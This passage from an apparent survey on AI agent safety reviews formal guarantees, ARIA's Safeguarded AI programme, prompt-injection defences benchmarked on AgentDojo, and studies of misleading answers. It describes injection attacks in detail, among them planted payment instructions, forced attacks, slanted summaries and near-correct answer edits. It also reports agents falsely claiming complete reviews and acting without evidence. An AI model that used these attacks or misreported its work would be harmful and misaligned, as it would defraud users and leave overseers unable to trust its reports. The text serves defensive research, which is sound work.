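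In response, Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people can verify them, and concentrating on infrastructure, such as hardware that provably doesn't leak its cryptographic keys. This is much more achievable, but as another commenter points out, it only partly protects against an AI system that acts outside that infrastructure.

### Whether a bound is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy by putting the doubts into the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model for $n$ steps should then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least

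$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guarantees are therefore much better for short tasks, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and re-verifying it before it continues. They also recommend monitoring whether events still fit the model and having a trustworthy backup system take over if they don't. A self-driving car's backup would have to bring it to a safe stop, since switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous.

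Dickson accepts that rough estimates of failure rates would be a more reasonable goal, but finds them much less interesting than a guarantee that a machine will never make a pathogen. Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising failure rates of zero. That is a fair criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly allows probabilistic bounds. The more serious difficulty is finding $\varepsilon$, because past errors are a poor guide when an attacker can steer the agent towards the situations the model gets wrong.

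Proponents also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the beliefs accurate. They further argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't mean people could audit such models. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

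### Whether outsiders can check the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let companies and countries that distrust each other check each other's AI systems. Dickson objects that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesizer without knowing whether the machine they received matches the one in the proof. The machine they received might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and finding out could mean taking it apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro propose addressing this with hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys, but they list formal models of tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

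Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time, because it would speed up theorem proving much more than modelling. In reply, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. AI systems have since passed that level, and they wrote most of the formal material for Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow. But Moon and Varshney deliberately left consequences out of that proof, and faster proving does not determine which utilities or default to use in a definition of harm.

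### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". One part would build modelling and proof tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. Nine teams received funding for the applications part in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

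ARIA then changed most of this plan. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency stopped the training part before choosing a team for its main phase, because ordinary commercial models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training to the tools. It later cancelled the second phase of work on applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish.

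Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives as a further reason in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The thesis still aims to model physical systems, with specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It also concedes some of the critics' points. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. Ammann also considers how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question to be an open problem.

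By early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The result closest to a world model came from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, which interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. The team was still working with companies to build and test AI systems based on this work. ARIA reported no deployed AI system with a proved guarantee about consequences in the physical world. Moving towards software is a sensible response to faster AI progress, but it leaves the hardest part of the programme's original idea largely untested.

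### How security experts rank formal verification

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Fourteen workshop participants scored the options for importance, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, while permission frameworks for agents ranked third. Formal verification was not among the ten most cost-effective areas, a ranking that also reflects the effort required and how much others are already doing.

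The item participants ranked was proof that an AI system cannot take specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without authorization, so the result is weak evidence about proofs of harmlessness against a world model. With so few participants, a difference of a few places above or below ninth probably means little. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company that sells agent-monitoring tools and could benefit from the recommendation on formal verification.

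## Attack benchmarks and the attacks that remain

A proof covers every input, but only for a model of the agent. A benchmark runs the real agent on a limited set of inputs, so it can expose a false assumption in the proof. It also measures how much useful work the agent still does. FIDES, CaMeL, TACIT, ELBA and Randori all use the same benchmark, AgentDojo.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. It also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent reads while doing a user task.

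The benchmark pairs every user task in a setting with every injection task in that setting, so the banking setting's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 pairs. The first version of the benchmark had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. A later version has more attacks on the workspace setting, and Odersky and colleagues ran 963 pairs.

Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the agent's answer and comparing the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

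In their own tests, an attack that addressed the model and the user by name succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of pairs. A simple defence, in which the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted data, cut the success rate to 7.5%. But this defence can't help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of pairs.

### Results for five systems

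Very few attacks succeeded against any of the systems with guarantees or related designs.

| System | Settings | Models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | all four | GPT-4o | 3 by AgentDojo's count, 0 after review |
| CaMeL | all four | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 1 of 1,926 |
| TACIT | all four | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 1 of 1,926 |
| ELBA | Slack | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 0 of 1,260 |
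| Randori | banking | GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus, MiMo-v2.5 | 2 of 1,296 |

FIDES, ELBA and Randori ran with their policy checks on. The CaMeL figures come from its developers' evaluation, which Odersky and colleagues reprint. The models, settings and attack wordings differ too much to rank the systems from this table.

The FIDES tests measured the effects of the label checks and the agent's design separately. Without checks, an ordinary agent let 152 genuine injections through. When Costa and colleagues checked labels before every tool call, no genuine injection got through with either the ordinary agent or FIDES. With no attacker present, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES completed 52.5% with its checks on. On travel tasks, FIDES completed only 41%, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent with checks. The checks allow many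 travel tools to run even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables helped little, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES reached 68%.

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's completion rates as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini on workspace tasks, TACIT completed 53% and CaMeL 81%. They also built a test of the property TACIT is meant to guarantee, that no classified data reaches the agent's output. It includes 11 tasks in which the user asks for the secrets outright or poses as someone entitled to them, a threat that AgentDojo leaves out. When the secrets were ordinary text, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of the 11 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. When they were in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper, neither model revealed any.

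The ELBA results suggest that AgentDojo's standard attacks are becoming less useful as a test. All four models, released in 2026, resisted all 105 Slack pairs under three attack wordings, even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a harsher method. ELBA reads data through sub-agents, and whenever a sub-agent's data contained an attack, they deleted the rest of that sub-agent's prompt, so the attacker's text was the only instruction the model received.

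Without policies, between 16% and 42% of these forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 runs violated them. AgentDojo's scorer flagged 29 runs in which the agent had only opened a fixed web address, but a manual review found no violation. These results are better evidence than the standard scores because the test assumes that the model already follows the attacker's instructions and measures whether the checks still stop the attack.

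The policies also blocked legitimate work. With no attack, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies, and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL fell from between 13 and 17 to between 4 and 6. (Garby and colleagues quote 8 tasks for ELBA and 7 for CaMeL with policies on, from an earlier version of the work in which ELBA was called TypeGuard.)

### The banking experiment

Garby and colleagues ran Randori on all 144 banking pairs, three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran the 16 user tasks three times with no attack, and repeated the tests on CaMeL with its policies on and off. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs never finished, so CaMeL's attack counts cover only the runs that did.

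| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
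| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Randori resisted every attack in the 97 pairs where the attacker needed a call that was not in the plan. Its two failures were among the other 47 pairs, where the attacker could use calls already in the plan.

Those 47 pairs are the real test of enforcement, but the standard attacks test it only weakly. CaMeL resisted attack in 279 of 282 runs on these pairs with its policies off, and Randori resisted in 421 of 423 with enforcement on. These rates are too close to show much about whether enforcement helped. The noninterference theorem and tests like ELBA's forced attacks provide much stronger support for enforcement.

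Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori combines near-perfect security with the utility of an unprotected agent, whereas CaMeL gives up one or the other. The completion rates fit that description, but Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so some of its advantage may come from looser rules rather than a better design.

### How to read the confidence intervals

Sixteen tasks are a small sample, and running each task three times doesn't make it a sample of 48. If a policy forbids a task, the second and third attempts will fail just as the first did. Garby and colleagues therefore average the three attempts at each task and treat the 16 averages as the data. With mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

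$$\bar{x} \pm 2.13 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{16}},$$

where 2.13 is the value from Student's t-distribution for 16 observations.

For CaMeL with policies on, the mean is 37.5% and the interval is ±26.6 percentage points. An interval that wide is possible only if six tasks succeeded on all three attempts and the other ten always failed. Scoring these tasks as ones and zeros gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and $2.13 \times 0.5/4 \approx 0.266$. The policies thus seem to have split the tasks into possible and impossible ones. Treating the 48 runs as independent would have given an interval of about ±14 points, which is far too narrow.

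Randori's 75% with GPT-5.2 has an interval of ±18.9 points, or about 56% to 94%. CaMeL's interval is about 11% to 64%, so the two overlap slightly. The runs under attack separate the systems better because they are measured by pair, and there are up to 144 pairs. In these runs with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 65% (±6.7 points) of user tasks and CaMeL completed 30% (±8.1 points), although only 233 of CaMeL's 432 runs count towards its figure.

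The security scores need a different method, because a perfect score has no spread and the formula above would give an interval of zero width. Garby and colleagues use the Wilson interval. When an agent resists all $n$ attacks, its lower limit is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

For the 47 harder pairs, this is $47/50.84$, or 92.4%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 7%.

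Even that limit holds only if the 47 pairs are a random sample of the attacks an agent will face. A fraudster doesn't pick attacks at random, and will repeat whichever one works. Willison likewise argues that catching 99% of injections is a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

### The replaced file

Randori's two failures came from the same pair. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Because the plan endorses whatever the file contains, the agent pays the attacker.

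Suppose Ines asks her assistant to pay the bill in `printer-march.txt`, and a fraudster has overwritten the file. Let $f$ be the printer's text and $f'$ the fraudster's. Both come from the same file, so both carry the label "untrusted". A policy $\pi$ that looks only at labels must treat them alike:

$$\mathrm{label}(f) = \mathrm{label}(f') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathrm{label}(f)) = \pi(\mathrm{label}(f')).$$

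It can allow both payments or block both. To allow only the printer's, the assistant would have to read the two texts and judge that one looks suspicious, and no theorem covers that judgement. Garby and colleagues call this the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences.

Removing endorsement easily blocks both payments, but Randori then cannot do three of the 16 banking tasks, all of which ask it to act on the contents of a file. Its completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The intervals around these figures overlap, but the cause is clear, since the payment tool rejects anything from a file. GPT-5.2, the only model on which the attack worked, was not tested without endorsement, so the conclusion that the attack would fail there rests on the tool's label check. FIDES has the same problem. Costa and colleagues traced many of its failures on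 banking tasks to files whose instructions the user had asked it to follow.

Asking Ines to approve each such payment would let the agent complete the task, but she would then be the last safeguard against an attack. CaMeL's developers, whom Willison quotes, give the burden on users as one reason prompt injection is not fully solved.

Two other remedies avoid judging the text. Paul's list of approved accounts would stop a payment to a stranger, but not one to the wrong supplier on the list. The firm could also have the printer sign its invoices cryptographically. The genuine text and the forgery would then have different labels, and a policy could tell them apart. The limit applies to labels that record only where the data was stored. Better records of who wrote the data would ease this limit, but suppliers would have to cooperate, and a signed invoice could still be wrong.

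### Whether four systems hit the same limit

Garby and colleagues support their reading by saying that four independent systems were left with the same kind of case. The evidence is a little less uniform, because there are two kinds of case.

The CaMeL paper also reports the attack in which a document directs a payment, and places it outside the threat model. The other successful attack on CaMeL was in the travel setting, where the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. TACIT's only failure had the same cause. The user asked for hotel A, and the attacker had planted praise for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo's scorer found the attacker's phrase in the answer.

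Costa and colleagues likewise discount attacks that change only the text of an answer. With its checks on, FIDES had no successful travel attacks, even by AgentDojo's count, so in that suite such attacks counted as successes only against the simpler agents they compared it with. The other attacks they discount show more flaws in the scoring. One counted as a success as soon as the agent requested a tool, even though the policy blocked the call. Another created a calendar event with no participants, which the policy allowed because it revealed nothing to anyone.

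The file case is more serious because money goes to a thief, whereas in the hotel case the agent did what the user asked, and any harm depends on whether the user believes the planted praise. Labels on tool calls can't prevent either one, so it is reasonable to see a limit of the method rather than a defect in one system. But only CaMeL and Randori provide evidence of the file case.

### What the scores cannot show

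Debenedetti and colleagues warned against using AgentDojo as a fixed list of attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against the next. In their tests, small changes in wording had large effects. Addressing the user by the wrong name cut an attack's success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%, and choosing the best of four wordings for each pair raised the rate by about 10%. Zhou and colleagues cite a stronger attacker, OpenAI's automated system GPT-Red, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. They also ran forced attacks, which remove wording as a factor, but they kept the benchmark's five Slack goals and so didn't search for harmful actions that the policy permits.

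AgentDojo's original design gives the agent one task at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. In a longer session, an attacker could also inject an instruction that tells the agent to wait until the user requests something that needs the payment tool.

The labels and policies in these tests come from researchers who know the benchmark. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it means the zero in the FIDES row measures enforcement with labels that already fit the attacks. Paul has no list of the fields a fraudster will use, and if he wrongly marks one as trusted, the checks will let its contents through.

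The suites are small and their tasks are fairly simple. ELBA's scores come from 21 user tasks and Randori's from 16. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which third parties sometimes give the agent helpful instructions. An agent that refuses all instructions from untrusted sources would probably complete fewer of these tasks.

The completion rates are also a poor measure of the mistakes an agent makes on its own. Some runs succeed by luck. One banking task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the model, which then picked out a large payment by its amount alone, changed the password and passed the test. With GPT-5.2 and no attacker, Randori failed 12 of its 48 runs, but the score doesn't distinguish a run that stopped with an error from one that paid the wrong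 supplier.

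## Misleading answers and false reports

The guarantees described so far apply to tool calls, but most of what Ines knows about her assistant's work comes from its final answer. FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls, so Ines gets the answer unchecked. The guarantee from Moon and Varshney doesn't cover truthfulness. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer could check every proposed step, including answers. But the obvious rule, that an answer must depend only on trusted data, would stop the assistant from telling Ines anything about an outsider's email.

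### Answers an attacker has changed

Ines might ask what readers think of the firm's new cookbook. The assistant fetches the reviews, has a quarantined model summarize them and shows her the result. If a rival has posted a review containing an instruction to the model, the summary can be slanted even though the assistant made exactly the tool calls she wanted.

*ObliInjection* (2025) tested an attack on AI summaries of Amazon reviews. One contaminated segment made the summary call the product useless in 99.0% of cases, or amazing in 97.7%, depending on the attacker's goal. An optimization procedure wrote the attack text, so an ordinary spiteful reviewer would probably succeed less often. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) hid an instruction in research papers that the model DeepSeek-Chat then reviewed. All three scores rose to the maximum, and the section on weaknesses shrank by about 88%.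 The model's stated confidence also rose to the maximum, so a reader could not have used it as a warning.

The attacker can also leave the answer correct and add to it. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the attacker tells the agent to finish the user's task and include a sentence giving the attacker's address as the contact for file support.

Current models resist most standard injections, but the goals of those injections usually have little to do with the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests goals that stay close to that request. In one example, a user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, and the injected text asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11. The paper's benchmark, NTBench, applies this idea to ten datasets covering question answering, summarization, extraction and code completion. A language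 model wrote instructions that each requested a nearly correct answer, and the testers inserted one at a random position in the document. A system message told the model under test that the document was untrusted. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three injection attempts succeeded.

| Model | Standard injection goals | Nearly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% |
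| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% |

Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The rates may be slightly too high, because human experts confirmed only 91.3% of the sampled target answers as wrong, and the six commercial models ran with reasoning off or set low. However, Gong and colleagues fixed the instructions in advance for all models, whereas an attacker would adapt them to the model.

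The same method works on tool calls. In a banking task, one injection moves the start date of a recurring payment by a day, and another raises the amount from 50 to 51. Both calls use the tool and account the user asked for, so a rule like Paul's would allow them.

Some manipulation involves no instructions. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites a study by Luo and Chen in which a single polluted web page moved up to 27% of consumer recommendations to a product that did not exist. A filter that searches for injected instructions will not detect a page that contains only false claims.

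### Errors with no attacker

A model can also give a wrong answer because it stopped investigating too soon. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 175 cases in which an agent should find out why no action is warranted and then take none, for example by refusing a refund. Ten combinations of model and agent software passed between 34.3% and 72.6% of the cases. The same systems were right in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases when they only had to judge a proposed action from a fixed description. They often failed because they ended the investigation early or acted before they had the evidence. An agent that stops early may still correctly tell a customer that no refund is due, but its answer is unreliable.

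Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured omissions more directly. They planted defects in sets of files, including software code, mathematical proofs and a team's list of planned work, and asked agents to review the files. Even in runs where they opened every file, agents failed to report 32.4% of the defects. Most omissions occurred because agents had not read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read them all, and 1.8% when they had not.

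### Reports of work that did not happen

An incomplete review does less damage if the agent admits that it is incomplete. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the dishonest case by comparing two judgements. Let $e = 1$ if the agent completed the task and $r = 1$ if its report indicates completion, with 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful when

$$e < r,$$

which happens only if the task is unfinished and the report indicates success.

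Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models on five review tasks, for 1,140 runs in total. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything, and the files fitted within every model's context window. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects in those runs.

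Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files opened, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Agents also make false reports in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The developer found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.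 When a developer objected and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined simulated customer service, where a program can compare the agent's closing message with the database. When agents failed, they claimed success 45% of the time on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This plausibly explains the difference, but one such setting is not enough to rule out other explanations.

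Asking another language model to read the transcript did little to identify false reports of success. None of the five judge models that Advani tested scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false from true successes. Confident closing language misled them. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Newer models with a narrower task may do much better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did, and its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06%. All these detectors still make mistakes, so none provides a guarantee.

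### What a label on the answer can warn of

FIDES carries labels through to the final answer, so the assistant could show a notice when an answer depends on untrusted sources. This notice would be reliable if the source labels were right, but it would appear on nearly every answer about Ines's mailbox, even though most of those answers would be correct.

An integrity label records where data came from, and an answer from trusted data can still be false. If Paul asks the assistant to review 40 contracts from the firm's own files, and it opens only 25 but says it read them all, that claim is labeled "trusted". No attacker took part in the false reports above, so integrity labels would not have flagged them.

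A developer can also restrict the form of an answer. FIDES lets the planning model specify a schema, such as yes or no, or one of several fixed categories, and the software makes it impossible for the quarantined model to reply in any other form. Costa and colleagues order these types by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{fixed categories} \;\sqsubseteq\; \text{free text}.$$

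This ordering underlies the exception that FIDES can make for yes-or-no answers.

Suppose Ines tells the assistant to pay the printer's €430 invoice if the carrier's email confirms that the books have arrived. The account and the amount come from her request. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one bit, $b$, and the program pays $430b$ euros. The books have not arrived, so $b$ should be 0, but a sentence hidden in the email makes the model return 1, and the firm pays the invoice.

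The schema did what it promised, since the email could not supply a new account, a larger sum or an instruction for the planning model. But it limits the attacker's choices, not their cost. With $n$ possible answers, the attacker again controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits, but if answer $i$ leads to a loss of $c_i$, the only limit on the damage is

$$\text{loss} \le \max_i c_i.$$

Here the information is one bit and the loss is €430. With an invoice for €40,000 and no payment limit, the information would still be one bit. The program would also pay if the model misread the email.

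### Bounds on how often outputs break a rule

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of proof. It calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule that a program can check, for example that the reply contains no email address from a list.

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply $s$ to prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

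$$\mu(s) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. Each branch adds a token, and each leaf is either a finished reply or an unfinished beginning. The program repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved leaf. If the reply is finished, it applies the rule; otherwise, it runs the model once and adds a branch for every next token. Let $C$ be the finished replies that satisfy the rule and $V$ those that violate it. The chance of a compliant reply lies between

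$$P_{\text{low}} = \sum_{s \in C} \mu(s) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{high}} = 1 - \sum_{s \in V} \mu(s).$$

If the compliant replies found so far have a total probability of 0.5 and the violations 0.2, the remaining 0.3 belongs to unresolved leaves, and the true probability of a compliant reply is between 0.5 and 0.8. One of those leaves might be the beginning "You can write to her at", with probability 0.2. If BEAVER follows it and finds that replies with a total probability of 0.18 give a listed address, the upper bound falls to 0.62. The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given level of detail with fewer runs of the model.

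Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt. To cover many prompts, the researchers drew 300 at random from a defined collection that combined requests for private email addresses with system prompts designed to extract them. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing a listed address. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the collection was risky for each of five open-weight models.

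Other methods sample replies instead of exploring the tree. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, describe the approach of C3LLM, which tests whole conversations. It links harmful questions of similar meaning in a graph, follows random paths through the graph and counts the conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns the count into a bound. If $n$ independent conversations produce no harmful answer, the upper end of the 95% interval is

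$$1 - 0.025^{1/n},$$

or about 1.2% for 300 conversations.

Lumos is a programming language for defining such collections of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, on driving scenes with no attacker. For right turns in the rain, they certified that at least 90% of the model's answers were incorrect or unsafe.

BEAVER's rule checks only the reply, so "No author has complained" gets the same verdict whether or not the mailbox contains complaints. A tester can supply the correct answer to each question in advance, as with the driving scenes, but Ines asks because she doesn't know the answer. Certificates are also easier to obtain for form than for content. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), 47 of 51 certificates at strict error limits came from a task involving JSON, a structured data format, and almost none came from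 question answering.

The certificate also depends on the collection of prompts. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B qualified for a 20% error limit on school science questions. With the confidence threshold from those questions, its error rate on a set about common misconceptions was nearly 31%. A fraudster's emails won't come from the tested collection. BEAVER's tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, and its bounds hold for only one setting of the model's randomness. A report on a morning's work is far longer, and the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length.

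### From an answer to an approval

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a slanted recommendation affects the user's decision. A seller controlled only the text attached to its own product, and could not see the user's data, change the product's listed facts or give the agent new permissions. The seller used this text to tell the agent to favour the product, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the user and offer help with the next steps.

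GPT-5 was the assistant, and six model configurations, including a second copy of GPT-5, played the users. In one of three test environments, users authorized the seller's product in 9.5% of runs with neutral text and 86.9% with the full attack. In the other two, the rate rose from 15.9% to 62.8% and from 27.0% to 60.6%. Using personal information made the most difference in the first environment. With GPT-5 as the user, the authorization rate was 43.8% when the agent was told only to favour the product and 79.9% when it was also told to use personal information. The agent already had this information, so the seller did not need it.

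Simulated users may be easier or harder to persuade than people, and the product always met the user's basic requirements, so the percentages are a poor forecast for real customers. But the experiment shows how an agent can influence what a user approves without breaking any access rule.

The same thing can happen at the publishing firm. A bindery on Paul's approved list puts instructions on its web page that lead the assistant to recommend the bindery to Ines and mention the deadline in her calendar. She replies, "Pay them the €480 deposit." FIDES treats a user's messages as trusted, so it labels her request trusted even though the reason for it came from an untrusted page. The account is approved, the amount is below the limit, and Ines wrote the request herself.

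Showing her the exact account and amount, as in Dongol's *Call Approval*, would not help, because she already agrees with both. She would need evidence that the assistant had not summarized, such as a competing quote that the program displays unaltered. If the assistant falsely reports that a delivery has arrived, a message from the warehouse would serve the same purpose.

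## Tests of mistaken but authorized actions

The bindery's web page steered Ines towards a payment. Costa and colleagues note that a model can also misunderstand its user when all its data is trustworthy. Several experiments from 2026 measure such mistakes on tasks with no attacker.

### Acting before checking

SafeActBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in October 2026, has 656 cases covering customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. In 175 of them, the agent should investigate and then do nothing. Before a consequential action, the agent must establish the facts that justify it. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for instance, it must confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and find out the amount.

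Let $\mathcal{R}(a)$ be the set of facts that action $a$ requires. Then

$$\mathrm{Supported}(a) \iff \text{the agent established every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ before } a.$$

The facts must be about the right object. An agent that has read the amount of charge C1, $49.99, has not established the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. A program replays the record of tool calls and fails the whole case if it finds a single unsupported action, wrong argument or missing step.

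| Protocol | What the agent must do | Cases | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | All ten configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | judge a proposed action from a fixed description | 86 | 97.7% | 77.9–97.7% |
| V0 | investigate, then take no action | 175 | 63.4% | 34.3–72.6% |
| V1 | investigate, then take one action | 131 | 60.3% | 31.3–61.1% |
| V2 | take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 60.6% | 12.1–65.2% |
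| V3 | take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 65.9% | 34.1–65.9% |

The ten configurations pair five models with two agent programs each. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest overall, at 67.2%, and GLM-5.2 in ZCode scored lowest, at 37.7%.

The agents' main failure was acting without the required facts. In the single-action cases where they acted at all, they did this between 37.0% and 66.9% of the time. Once they had the facts, nine of the ten configurations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. In a further test on 43 of these cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, and three configurations still acted in about half of the runs. A system message warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The agents became much more cautious when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing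 record, perhaps because the assurance conflicted with what the tools returned.

An agent can fail a case without harming anyone. For example, it fails if it refunds the right charge without checking it, even though the customer gets the correct amount. The best score therefore does not mean that a third of the agent's actions would hurt somebody.

As with agents' false reports, integrity labels would have stopped few of these failures, but a rule about actions could stop more. Whether an action is supported depends only on what happened earlier in the run, so "no refund until the agent has read the eligibility record for the same charge" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce. The difficult part is writing $\mathcal{R}(a)$. The benchmark specifies the requirements for every case, and Paul would have to specify them for every kind of action his assistant can take. Such a monitor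 also can't make an agent resume an abandoned investigation or interpret a record correctly.

### Doing more than the user asked

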